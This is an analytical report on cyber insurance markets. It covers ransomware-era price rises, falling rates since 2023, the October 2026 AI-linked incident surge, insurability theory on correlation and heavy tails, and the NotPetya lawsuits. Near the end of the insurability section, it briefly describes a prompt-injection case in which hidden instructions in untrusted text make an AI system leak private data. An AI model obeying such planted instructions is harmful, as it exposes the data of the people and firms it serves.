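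Events outside the insurance market may also have slowed the growth in claims costs. Many ransomware gangs worked from Russia and Ukraine, so the war may have disrupted them, and arrests may have deterred others. But the slowdown began before the invasion. Losses and legal costs on standalone US policies nearly doubled in 2020, according to Howden, and costs across the market grew only about half as fast in 2021. In June 2022, S&P Global quoted a Marsh broker in London who saw "a kind of plateau of claims" (Dyson, 2022).

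Victims may also have become less willing to pay. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, which NAIC cites, found that the share of victims refusing to pay had risen to 64%, although this was after the hard market. Refusal is partly a result of the controls, since a firm with tested backups has less need for the decryption key. When a victim refuses, the insurer still has to cover restoration and lost income, which often cost more than the ransom.

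Comparing insured firms that adopted the controls with similar firms that did not would help separate these explanations. If war and arrests were responsible, claims should have fallen in both groups. Market-wide loss ratios combine the two groups, so they cannot be used for this comparison. The controls probably prevented some claims, but the published figures do not show how many. Higher prices did more to restore insurers' profits.

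### A persistent crime that stayed insurable

Insurers as a whole kept covering ransomware, but on worse terms and at higher prices. The number of US cyber policies fell by 6.8% in 2021, then recovered to 3.9 million in 2022, about 600,000 more than in 2019. Half of Marsh's clients had cyber cover in 2021, up from 47% the year before, even as their rates were doubling. NAIC concluded that higher rates had contributed more to premium growth than new buyers or broader cover had.

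Loss ratios returned to about their 2019 level in 2022, and Tashima, an actuary who chairs the American Academy of Actuaries' cyber risk committee, puts the average between 40% and 50% from 2022 to 2024. That gave insurers a reason to keep selling and competitors a reason to enter the market.

Insurers could respond to ransomware by raising prices at yearly renewals. The gangs wanted money and mostly extorted one firm at a time, so claims arrived in a fairly steady stream that insurers could count. Insurers could then pass the cost on to all their customers within about two years, without the surge threatening the market as a whole. Prices lagged behind the threat, though, and they reflected only part of it because policyholders were also bearing more of each loss themselves.

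## Why have prices fallen since 2023 while attacks rose?

Cyber insurance rates worldwide fell for thirteen quarters in a row from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, according to Marsh's index. Over the same period, insurers received a growing number of claims, and security companies counted record numbers of ransomware victims.

### How far prices have fallen

Global rates fell by 6%, 7% and 6% in the first three quarters of 2025, according to TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about cyber risk insurance issues*. The table continues the series with figures from *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026), Marsh's *Global commercial insurance rates fall 6% in Q2 2026* (2026), Dyson (2026), Hemenway (2026), *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, and Financial Express' *India's property insurance rates fall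 up to 45% amid excess capacity*.

| Change in cyber rates on a year earlier | Global | United States | Another region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | −7% | −3% | Latin America and the Caribbean −14% |
| First quarter 2026 | −5% | close to flat | United Kingdom −7% |
| Second quarter 2026 | −4% | −2% | India, Middle East and Africa −14% |
| Third quarter 2026 | −4% | flat | India, Middle East and Africa −10% |

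A client that renews in the third quarter of each year, and whose rate moved with the global average, paid about 10% less for the same cover in 2026 than in 2024.

In the United States the fall seems to have ended. The broker Lockton found a median drop of only 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and expected rates to stay flat or rise by up to 5% in the next quarter (*Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues*). In June, AM Best's Christopher Graham still described the decline as accelerating (Mixides, 2026, *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market*), but Marsh's figures suggest the opposite.

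DUAL, an agency that writes policies on insurers' behalf, gives the steepest estimate. It puts the fall outside the US at 43% between late 2023 and early 2026, or about 22% a year. None of Marsh's regional figures in the table is above 14%. DUAL combines public data with its own, which may include more of the customers insurers compete hardest for. In Britain, for example, Marsh reported an average fall of 7% in early 2026, but falls of 12% for mid-sized clients and 19% for those with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion. DUAL belongs to the broker Howden, as Global Reinsurance notes, and earns its income from premiums, so it has a financial interest in warning that prices are near their floor.

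Cover has also become broader and retentions lower. Christopher Burgess, who runs the insurer Markel's international cyber business, told Dyson that cover was "broader than ever". So Marsh's index probably understates how much cheaper cover has become, just as it understated how much more expensive cover became in the hard market. But a Marsh broker told Dyson that prices were still higher than before 2019.

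### Claims rose, but by less than attacks

US insurers reported 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, according to Hinton (2026), *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*. Claims rose by almost 40% in 2024 and by another 20% in 2025, a total increase of about two-thirds. Premiums collected by US-based insurers barely grew over the same period, from about $7.25 billion in 2023 (American Academy of Actuaries) to $7.46 billion in 2025, and part of that increase was business that Beazley moved onshore.

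The number of policies grew by 33% in 2025, faster than the number of claims, so claims per thousand policies fell from about 10.7 to 9.6. This overstates the improvement, because most of the new policies were endorsements, which make up 63% of policies but only 4% of premiums. The number of primary cyber policies grew by 13.6%, so if nearly all claims came from those, claims per primary policy rose by about 6%.

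The loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53%, partly because prices fell. A 3% price cut, the size of the US fall in late 2025, would have raised the ratio to 50.2% with no change in claims. That is about a third of the increase, and costlier or more frequent claims would have to account for the rest.

Individual insurers' ratios swing far more than the average. Starr's fell from 96% in 2024 to under 4% in 2025. An insurer looking only at its own results would have trouble telling a trend from a bad year.

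Average claims also rose for large companies and fell for smaller ones. Among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, Chubb's average claim doubled from $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, while the number of claims per 100 policies fell from 15 to 10. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost per policy of $330,000 in 2024 and $440,000 in 2025, an increase of a third. Insurance Journal reported that Chubb attributed the larger claims to lost income and to lawsuits over breaches and privacy. For small and mid-sized companies, NAIC cites a fall in Chubb's average claim from $215,000 to $142,000, although Chubb's own report called claims from small firms stable. Coalition's average claim fell by 19%.

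Ransomware shows the widest gap between attacks and insured losses. The security company ZeroFox counted about 718 extortion incidents a month in 2026, a quarter more than in 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Attackers Will Go After What Companies Already Trust, ZeroFox's 2027 Forecast Says*). Another security company, GuidePoint, counted a record 2,760 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026. Both companies sell protection against the attacks they count. Such tallies depend largely on the names that gangs publish, and gangs mostly publish victims who refuse to pay. If more victims refuse, the tally can grow even when the number of attacks does not.

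More victims seem to be refusing to pay ransoms. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in negotiations GuidePoint handled, the share of clients who paid fell from 50% to 21% in a year, while the average payment among those who paid rose from $240,000 to $321,000. Averaged over all cases, including those where the victim paid nothing, the ransom fell from $120,000 to about $67,000. There were only 29 cases, and about six ended in payment. The insurer Cowbell has more data and found that average ransom payments had fallen by about 44% over several years, according to *Ransom Payments Drop 44% Even as Cyber Claims Surge, Cowbell Reports* (Risk & Insurance, 2026).

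Ransoms are only one part of the cost. A security adviser quoted by TechTarget said that ransomware claims had become less frequent but more expensive. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) cites research by the insurer Allianz in which ransomware still accounts for roughly 60% of the value of large cyber claims.

S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* credits faster detection, insurers' security requirements and policyholders' own spending with keeping losses down. It adds that insurers have been dropping or repricing their worst business. If that is right, prices fell while attacks rose partly because insured firms were better defended than the average target.

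### Why insurers cut prices anyway

Insurers had room to cut prices because US loss ratios were between 40% and 50% from 2022 to 2024. An insurer that pays out 45% of its premiums in claims but would accept 60% can lower its rates by a quarter even if claims stay the same. At least part of the fall in prices since 2023 was therefore a correction of the sharp increases in 2021 and 2022.

Those profits attracted competitors. Marsh attributes the falling prices to strong profits, surplus capital, cheaper reinsurance and better investment returns, and it reports the same pressures across most kinds of business insurance. Property rates fell by 10% in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as cyber rates. John Donnelly, Marsh's president of global placement, said a quiet US hurricane season had helped sustain the supply of cover and competition among insurers. Many insurers back their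 property and cyber policies with the same capital, so a year with few storms can make cyber cover cheaper regardless of how many attacks there are.

Serena France-Hayhurst, who places cyber insurance for Marsh in Britain, said insurers compete hardest for firms that have never bought cyber cover. She told Dyson the British retail market was "a bit of a bloodbath". New underwriting agencies, which set prices and sell policies using other insurers' capital, added to the competition, though she said fewer were arriving than 18 months earlier.

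Cyber reinsurance prices fell by 32% at the January 2026 renewals, the steepest fall on record in an index kept by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*. At that rate, an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and spends $10 million of it on reinsurance would save $3.2 million. It could then cut its customers' rates by about 3%, close to the yearly fall in Marsh's global index, and keep the same profit.

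Some of the most expensive attacks also cost insurers little. Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, stopped production on 1 September 2025 after a cyberattack and did not resume making cars for five weeks. Uddagiri reports in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0* that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of cyber events, put the damage at about £1.9 billion ($2.58 billion), the most for any cyber event in the country's history. The government guaranteed a loan to the company. Insurers paid little because the loss was largely uninsured, and Dyson gives missing or inadequate cover as one reason why the best-known attacks of 2025 did not push prices up.

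The loss would have equalled about 17% of a year's cyber premiums worldwide. Insurers would not have covered all of it, because some of the cost fell on the carmaker's suppliers and no firm buys that much cover. Marks & Spencer recovered £100 million after its attack, and underwriters would have noticed even a few payments of that size. But a market source told S&P Global (2025) late that year that no loss had been serious enough to move prices, and a broker at Gallagher had not seen any insurer stop covering retailers, manufacturers or airlines.

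Insurers responded to the attack on Jaguar Land Rover by selling more cover. Burgess described new products for small suppliers that lose profits when a large customer shuts down. These policies fill a gap, but they also mean one attack on a manufacturer could lead to claims from many firms.

The figures that US insurers file with regulators also omit some large companies that insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. According to Fred Eslami of AM Best, companies with strong security have been moving some or all of their cyber risk into captives for several years.

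### How large is the market?

Rising sales have roughly offset falling rates, so total premiums have changed little. The reinsurer Munich Re put worldwide cyber premiums at $15.3 billion in 2024 and close to $15 billion in 2025. CNA reported that the research firm GlobalData expects premiums to grow 6.9% to $16.6 billion in 2026, which implies about $15.5 billion for 2025.

Differences in definition could explain the half-billion-dollar gap between the two estimates for 2025. For the United States alone, AM Best gives $7.5 billion for 2025 and the NAIC gives $9.46 billion, because the NAIC also counts policies sold by insurers based abroad. Worldwide totals may also differ in how they treat captives, exchange rates and cyber cover packaged with other insurance.

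The forecasts diverge more. Munich Re sells cyber reinsurance and has reasons to want the market to grow, but it has cut its forecast for 2030 from more than $30 billion to $28 billion. Reaching $28 billion would still require growth of about 13% a year. GlobalData forecasts $18.3 billion for 2027, 10% more than in 2026. Growth at that pace would bring the market to only about $24 billion by 2030.

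### The surge of October 2026

In October 2026, many security companies and insurers reported a sudden rise in incidents. Marsh's clients reported 105 in the last two weeks of the month, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. The difference is too large to be chance, although late May may have been unusually quiet. Meredith Schnur, who heads Marsh's US and Canadian cyber practice, attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI.

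Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported sharp increases, though they were not all counting the same thing (The Business Times, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*). The table lists some of their answers alongside figures that two Japanese insurers gave at earnings briefings in November (The Straits Times, *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers*).

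| Company | What it counted in October 2026 | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokio Marine (insurer) | Claim notifications | Usual level | 3 times as many |
| Sompo (insurer) | Claims | Average of the previous year | 2.5 times as many |
| GuidePoint | Calls for help from regular customers | Not stated | 5 times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | October 2025 | 3 times as many |
| Cisco | Incidents | 2026 average | More than double |
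| Kroll | Incidents | October 2025 | +72% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | +41%, with severe cases level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | October 2025 | +27% |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | No change |

The number of calls for help probably exaggerates the increase in attacks. Some responders were turning victims away, and a victim refused by one company will call another, so several companies may have counted the same break-in. Comparisons with October 2025 also include a year of ordinary growth as well as any sudden jump. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek described his company's 41% as part of "a year-long climb in volume", and ZeroFox's monthly count was already 25% above its 2025 average.

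The Japanese insurers' figures are harder to dismiss, because both insurers compared October with their recent experience, and policyholders have to notify their insurer to be paid. Yet Tokio Marine expected its losses to stay within its plan for the year. This fits Beek's account that minor intrusions were spiking while severe cases were not, since many minor intrusions would fall within the policyholder's retention.

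The security firms sell help to victims, and Marsh and the Japanese insurers sell insurance, so reporting a surge helps their business. Sophos and Huntress had the same incentive but reported no increase, which makes their figures more credible. Sophos billed 23% more hours on a flat number of cases, however, so its average case took more work.

### What insurers have done about prices since October

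Marsh's latest index stops at the end of September, so it cannot include any reaction to the surge. *Zurich posts record P&C premiums as rates signal a turning point* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Zurich said on 12 November that its cyber rates were falling more slowly. cash.ch's *Zurich legt in profitablen Bereichen weiter zu* also reports that the company described weaker pressure on prices, not an increase. Zurich's view matters because it has just bought Beazley, which makes it the largest cyber insurer in the US, according to AM Best.

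A week later, Tokio Marine said it might cap payouts or tighten terms for some customers, depending on their risk. It still expected its cyber business to make a profit in the year to March 2027. Enquiries to Sompo about buying more cover had tripled. Underhill (2026), published by the insurer Coalition, reported the company's warning that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums, but this is not evidence that premiums have risen.

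By early December, no large insurer appeared to have announced a general rate increase in response to the events of October, and terms for the January 2027 cyber renewals had not come out. Hannover Re, a large reinsurer, said on 25 November that negotiations for reinsurance as a whole were running later than usual and centred on price (Evans, 2026, *Reinsurance renewals running later than usual, focus remains largely on price*).

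### How long prices take to follow losses

The US loss ratio rose in 2024 and again in 2025, and rates stopped falling only in the third quarter of 2026. Prices responded faster to ransomware in 2020, when losses were heavier and reinsurers were withdrawing. This time reinsurers have been cutting their prices, so insurers have been able to keep competing as their margins shrank.

Third-party claims may lengthen the delay further because they settle slowly. They are rising by 30% a year, according to AM Best figures reported by Insurance Journal, and AM Best warns that the costs may keep growing after the year has closed. In February, the broker Lockton reported that premiums had fallen 11% in 2025 while incidents rose 20%. Its cyber head told Insurance Times that claims from earlier years were reducing profits and that prices were near the lower end of what insurers could sustain.

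DUAL projects that US insurers' claims and expenses together will exceed their premiums by 2027 if current trends continue. S&P Global Ratings thinks gradual price increases are more likely than a long run of losses followed by a sudden correction. Its analysis dates from the summer, before the October surge.

How much October matters depends on whether the increase lasts. If US claims ran at three times their usual level for one month and then returned to normal, the year's total would rise by a sixth and the loss ratio would go from 53% to about 62%, which insurers could absorb. If claims stayed that high all year and the average cost per claim didn't change, the loss ratio would reach 159%. Rates would have to triple to bring it back to 53%, about as much as they rose between 2019 and 2022.

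Insurers will need several months of claims to know which of these they face. Because policies renew yearly, an insurer that waited until July 2027 to raise its rates would still have some customers paying the old rates in June 2028.

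## When is a risk insurable, and what does correlation change?

Ransomware stayed insurable because insurers could raise premiums until they covered claims again. Some risks have no workable price, because one bad year could bankrupt the insurer or because the premium would be about as large as the loss. Baruch Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) lists the conditions that make a risk insurable, and economists still use the list.

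### Berliner's criteria

Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, applied nine criteria from Berliner's book to cyber insurance.

| Criterion | What it requires | Verdict for cyber insurance in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and independently of one another, and insurers can estimate how likely they are | Problem |
| Maximum possible loss | No single event could bankrupt the insurer | No problem |
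| Average loss | The typical loss is moderate | No problem |
| Loss exposure | Enough losses happen each year | No problem |
| Information | Customers do not know far more about their own risk than the insurer does, or grow careless once they have cover | Problem |
| Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs, and customers can afford it | Shrinking problem |
| Cover limits | The policy pays enough to be worth buying | Problem |
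| Public policy | Insurance does not encourage crime or cover trivial losses | Minor problem |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | Minor problem |

Some of these conclusions are out of date. The concerns about too few policies and too little data date from when US insurers collected about $1.3 billion a year in cyber premiums. By the NAIC's count, the US market was about seven times that size in 2025. Many insurers now also test applicants' networks, so they know more about their customers.

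Biener and colleagues' verdict on the maximum possible loss now looks too optimistic. They reasoned that the largest cyber losses had been smaller than other business losses, and that policy limits protect insurers. But a limit caps only what each policy pays, and one event can trigger many policies at once. CyberCube, which sells models of cyber catastrophes to insurers, puts the combined limits of the world's cyber policies at nearly $3 trillion, against premiums of just over $16 billion a year. An event that used up 1% of those limits would cost insurers about $30 billion, almost two years of premiums.

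The maximum loss therefore depends on whether losses are independent, which is part of the randomness criterion. To test this, Biener and colleagues extracted 994 cyber losses from a database of publicly reported business losses between 1971 and 2009. Only 16.8% were linked to a loss at another firm, compared with 25% of the other losses in the database.

That finding is weak evidence about today's market. The data end before ransomware became a large criminal business, and 79% of the cases came from financial firms. The largest loss counted as cyber was $13.3 billion of money laundering through a branch of the Bank of China. The study also counted losses linked to another firm, which does not measure how many firms one event could hit.

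### Pooling independent losses

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 5% chance a year of a $200,000 claim. The insurer should expect 500 claims a year, costing $100 million. The number of claims will vary from year to year, and the standard deviation measures how far a typical year falls from the average.

If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of their number is √(np(1−p)), where n is the number of firms and p is each firm's chance of a claim. With 10,000 firms and a 5% chance, that is about 22 claims, or $4.4 million. In 99 years out of 100, claims would cost less than about $110 million. At a target loss ratio of 60%, the insurer would collect $167 million in premiums, so even a bad year would leave it with money for its other costs.

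### How a small correlation changes the total

Correlation measures how strongly two things tend to happen together, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always coincide. Suppose that every pair of firms has a correlation (ρ) of 0.05. When one firm has a claim, the chance that any other firm has one in the same year is then 9.75% instead of 5%. The variance of the number of claims becomes:

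Var = np(1−p)[1+(n−1)ρ]

The part in square brackets accounts for correlation between pairs of firms. Each of the 10,000 firms has 9,999 others that tend to claim in the same years as it does, so a small correlation counts thousands of times. The bracket equals 1 + 9,999 × 0.05, or about 501. This raises the variance from 475 to about 238,000 and the standard deviation from 22 claims to 488, or about $98 million, while the expected total stays at $100 million.

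Selling more policies does not solve the problem. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger insurer, with the standard deviation as a share of expected claims in brackets.

| Firms insured | Expected claims | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $0.44 million (44%) | $1.06 million (106%) |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $4.4 million (4.4%) | $98 million (98%) |
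| 1,000,000 | $10 billion | $44 million (0.4%) | $9.7 billion (97%) |

If firms' claims are independent, an insurer can make its results almost as predictable as it likes by insuring more firms. But growing from 10,000 firms to a million barely improves predictability when the correlation between claims is 0.05.

Correlations too small to notice can still matter. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, call these "micro-correlations". Legal Planet's *Insurance in a complex world* (2009) describes their example of flood losses in US counties. Two counties picked at random show almost no correlation, but a connection appears when the losses of 500 counties are added together, because large weather systems affect distant places. In the portfolio of 10,000 firms, a correlation of 0.001 would more than triple the standard deviation, from $4.4 million to $14.5 million.

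The correlation and the standard deviation do not determine how bad a rare year would be. Suppose every firm has the same chance of a claim in a given year, but that chance changes from year to year. If it varies smoothly, following a beta distribution (a standard curve for uncertain percentages), the worst year in 100 would cost about $440 million. Alternatively, the chance might be 4.5% in 99 years out of 100 and 53% in the remaining year. Claims would then cost about $90 million in an ordinary year and $1.07 billion in the bad one.

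Both patterns have an expected cost of $100 million and a correlation of 0.05. But an insurer in the rare-shock case could collect decades of steady claims data without seeing any sign of the correlation.

### Frequent losses and correlated losses

If attacks become more common but stay independent, so that each firm has a 20% chance of a claim, the expected total rises to $400 million. The variance in the number of claims is 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1,600, so the standard deviation is 40 claims, which is only $8 million.

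An insurer pays expected claims from premiums and covers worse years from capital, which is money its owners keep in the business. The table assumes that the insurer wants enough capital to survive 99 years out of 100 and that its owners want a return of 10% a year on it. The correlated case uses the smooth pattern.

| | 5% chance, independent | 5% chance, correlation of 0.05 | 20% chance, independent |
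|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Standard deviation | $4.4 million | $98 million | $8 million |
| Claims in the worst year of 100 | $110 million | $440 million | $419 million |
| Capital needed above expected claims | $10 million | $340 million | $19 million |
| Expected claims per firm | $10,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Yearly cost of capital per firm | $100 | $3,400 | $190 |

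The frequent losses and the correlated losses produce almost the same worst year. The insurer with frequent losses is safe because its premiums pay for nearly all of them every year, but its policies cost four times as much, and some customers may not pay that. The insurer with correlated losses charges modest premiums but can go bankrupt unless it holds $340 million in capital that it rarely uses. Under the rare-shock pattern it would need nearly $1 billion, and the cost of holding that capital would be about as large as the expected claims.

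An increase in the frequency of claims can act like a correlated loss for a while. If every firm's chance of a claim rose from 5% to 20% just after the insurer had sold its policies, claims would cost $400 million against $167 million of premiums. At the next renewals, the insurer could charge for the higher rate, as insurers did with ransomware, and the losses would then be ordinary, though expensive. But if the frequency kept changing, the insurer would be basing each year's prices on out-of-date claims.

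A risk can also be both frequent and correlated. With a 20% chance of a claim and a correlation of 0.05, expected claims would be $400 million and the standard deviation $179 million. Biener and colleagues cite a 2013 history of cyber conflict, edited by Healey, which showed that past cyber incidents had been widespread or prolonged, but not both. Ownerless AI agents could in principle cause incidents that are both.

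### Correlation inside a firm and across firms

The formula treats each firm as a single unit, but a firm has many computers that can fail together. *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) separates correlation inside a firm, which affects whether the firm wants insurance, from correlation across the firms an insurer covers, which affects the price the insurer must charge.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 computers, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs $2,000. If the failures are independent, the firm loses about ten computers a year, or $20,000. It can budget for that and has little need for insurance. If all 1,000 fail together once in 100 years, the average yearly cost is still $20,000, but insurance is worth buying because the firm faces a $2 million loss at an unknown time.

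The same reasoning applies to the insurer, except that correlation makes its position worse. Insurance should therefore work best for attacks that cripple one firm but do not spread to others. Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, a companion paper by Böhme and Kataria, gives attacks by employees as an example. An employee with access can damage many of the firm's systems but does not affect the insurer's other customers. Damage from worms is correlated both within a firm and across firms, because worms copy themselves from machine to machine. Most ransomware claims have been closer to the employee's attack, because gangs usually extort one firm at a time.

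Böhme and Kataria also tried to measure the correlations, which earlier authors had mostly supported with anecdotes. They used records from honeynets, networks of decoy computers that log the attacks they receive. One of their models, the beta-binomial, works like the smooth pattern above, in which the chance of attack varies from one period to another. They acknowledged that their estimates were rough. Honeynets also record attacks rather than losses. An attack that reaches a thousand firms in a week may harm only a few of them, so claims could be less correlated than attacks.

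Twenty years later, good estimates are still rare. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) models a set of policies that pay when cloud providers fail. Because historical data on outages are scarce, the study assumes the correlations between providers, guided by a 2018 report from the Lloyd's insurance market. It uses positive or weak correlations, since a failure at one provider rarely makes a failure at another less likely. An insurer with as little data would be deciding how much capital to hold partly by guessing these correlations.

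### Heavy tails

Every claim in the portfolio example costs $200,000, but real losses vary enormously. Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones are common enough to dominate the total. The sizes of earthquakes and wars are heavy-tailed, while human heights are not, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

The newest estimate for cyber events comes from *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026). The "kittens" are events with more than one victim and less than $1 billion of economic losses. The researchers used a language model to find insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that shared a cause. They found more than 150 events, involving over 5,000 claims. They checked 600 of the model's labels by hand and found four errors.

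The researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. They did not use insurers' payments, which exclude part of each loss because of retentions and limits. Event sizes were consistent with a power law, in which events ten times as large are always rarer by the same factor. The best estimate of that factor was about 5.5.

If events ten times as large are less than ten times as rare, they contribute more to the average yearly loss than the smaller events do. If they are only 5.5 times as rare, they contribute 1.8 times as much, and events ten times larger again contribute still more. The average then depends mostly on the largest possible events, which insurers may never have seen.

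Henderson and colleagues draw a more comforting conclusion. The largest event in their data is the 2023 breach of the file-transfer software MOVEit. They calculate that an event 100 times that size would happen about once every 206 years and cost roughly $200 billion. Two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than that.

The 206-year estimate is very uncertain. The researchers refitted the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of their data and averaged the waiting times, which had a standard deviation of 621 years. A few very long waits can pull up this average. If the wait were 20 years for half the curves and 392 years for the other half, the average wait would be 206 years, but the average yearly chance would be 2.6%, or about once in 38 years.

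The estimate also fits the history of large events imperfectly. The researchers predict an event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years, yet if MOVEit cost $1 billion, there have been nine events of that size since 1998. They reply that 82% of the economic losses from large events came between 1998 and 2004, and that victim counts only roughly match costs. Huge events could also be rarer than they assume. They chose the power law to examine the worst case, but two curves on which huge events are much rarer fitted slightly better, though not significantly so. Firms' reactions may also limit how far an event can grow. During NotPetya, companies that heard about other victims switched off their own computers.

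### When sharing the risk makes it worse

Insurers usually handle large risks by sharing them, often through reinsurance. With heavy enough tails, sharing can backfire even when the risks are independent.

Suppose two insurers each cover one catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance a year of a loss larger than its capital. They agree to split every loss equally. Each can now survive a loss up to twice its capital but is exposed to two catastrophes. If a loss twice as large is only a quarter as likely, each catastrophe has a 0.25% chance of causing failure, so an insurer's total chance of failure falls from 1% to about 0.5%. If the losses followed Henderson and colleagues' power law, a loss twice as large would still be about 60% as likely. The chance of failure would then rise to about 1.2%, and both insurers would fail together.

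Real losses are finite, and policies have limits. Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, show that the result can still hold approximately when losses are bounded, if the number of risks is small compared with the largest possible loss. Suppose no loss in the example could exceed 50 times an insurer's capital. If ten insurers shared their risks, each would have a nearly 2% chance of failing. If several hundred did, the chance would be far below 1%, because each insurer's share of the largest possible loss would be small.

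*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) describes how this can stop a market from forming. Insurers have limited liability, so their owners can lose no more than the capital they have invested. A loss 50 times an insurer's capital therefore costs its owners no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it, but sharing that loss among a few insurers could bankrupt them all. This makes sharing risk in small groups unattractive, so the large group that would work may never form. Insurers may then refuse to cover catastrophes even though the market as a whole has enough capital. The researchers suggest that a central agency might help insurers coordinate.

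The theory may apply to cyber risk. Eling and Schnell (2018), in *Extreme cyber risks and the non-diversification trap*, constructed portfolios of cyber risks and found that diversifying them increased the risk. They argue that this helps explain why many insurers were reluctant to sell cyber cover widely. The market has grown since then, and reinsurers take roughly half of all premiums, so insurers have not been fully trapped. But limits and exclusions that keep much of the worst risk off insurers' books helped the market grow, so its growth does not show that pooling works for the largest events.

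Estimates of how heavy the tail is also depend on the data. Biener and colleagues found a lighter tail for cyber losses than for other business losses, but they studied losses at individual firms, mostly from before the recent large incidents involving shared software.

### When a loss is almost certain

Insurance can also fail at the other extreme, where losses are so frequent that little uncertainty is left to insure. A firm that is sure to lose $200,000 would have to pay more than $200,000 for insurance, because the premium also has to cover the insurer's costs.

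The table gives the premium for a $200,000 claim at a target loss ratio of 60%.

| Yearly chance of the claim | Expected loss | Premium | Premium as a share of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10,000 | $16,700 | 8% |
| 20% | $40,000 | $66,700 | 33% |
| 50% | $100,000 | $166,700 | 83% |
| 60% | $120,000 | $200,000 | 100% |
| 90% | $180,000 | $300,000 | 150% |

At a 5% chance of loss, the firm pays $6,700 more than its expected loss to avoid a sudden bill of $200,000, which may be a good bargain. At 50%, it pays $166,700 every year and saves only $33,300 in a year when the loss happens. At 60%, the premium reaches $200,000, so insurance can never save the firm money. Insurers might accept a higher loss ratio for predictable losses, but an insurer that kept only 10% of premiums would still charge the full $200,000 at a 90% chance.

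Prevention becomes a better use of money as losses become more frequent. Suppose a firm faces a possible $200,000 claim and can halve its chance by spending $30,000 a year on security. At a 5% chance, the spending reduces expected losses by only $5,000 a year, so it does not pay for itself. At 30% it breaks even, and at 60% it reduces expected losses by $60,000. A firm can bear small, frequent losses that cost too much to prevent, as it does under a retention.

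Some losses are close to certain because of how a system is designed. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a shortened version of Berliner's list to AI and gives the example of a system that can read private data, receives text from untrusted sources and can send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in the text that make the system leak the data. The researchers argue that the firm needs to fix the design before an insurer covers the risk.

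Cyber insurance as a whole is far from this point. Automated attacks reach most networks constantly, but few do enough damage to cause a claim. Coalition's claims rate of 1.54% in 2025 would have to rise almost fortyfold to reach 60%. Long before that, insurers would probably raise retentions and refuse the firms with the weakest security, as they did with ransomware.

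## What did the NotPetya lawsuits decide about war exclusions?

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. Some of their insurers refused to pay, arguing that Russia was behind the attack and that their policies excluded hostile acts by governments. The drug company Merck and the snack company Mondelez sued their insurers. Merck won in two New Jersey courts and settled before the state's highest court ruled. Mondelez settled before its jury reached a verdict.

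### How NotPetya spread and what it cost

Many companies in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E. Doc to send tax data to the government. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division's appeal ruling, gives Merck's account of the break-in. Attackers got into the developer's systems before mid-April 2017 and hid backdoors in its software updates. A Merck server in Ukraine checked for updates automatically, which gave the attackers a way into Merck's network. NotPetya came in through the same software and infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total.

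NotPetya encrypted the data on each machine and displayed a ransom demand. Some victims paid within hours, but the malware's makers had not designed it to be reversed, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*.

The best-known estimates of NotPetya's cost come from Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk that estimates insurers' losses from catastrophes. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* (July 2019) puts the total cost at $10 billion, of which more than $3 billion was insured. Two companies' claims made up over 80% of the insured loss. PCS had earlier attributed about $2 billion to Merck alone, according to *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* (Evans, 2018).

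Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That can't mean 80% of the $10 billion, because it would leave only $2 billion for the rest of the world, and Merck, FedEx and the shipping company Maersk together lost about $2.7 billion, mostly outside Ukraine. ESET was probably counting infected machines.

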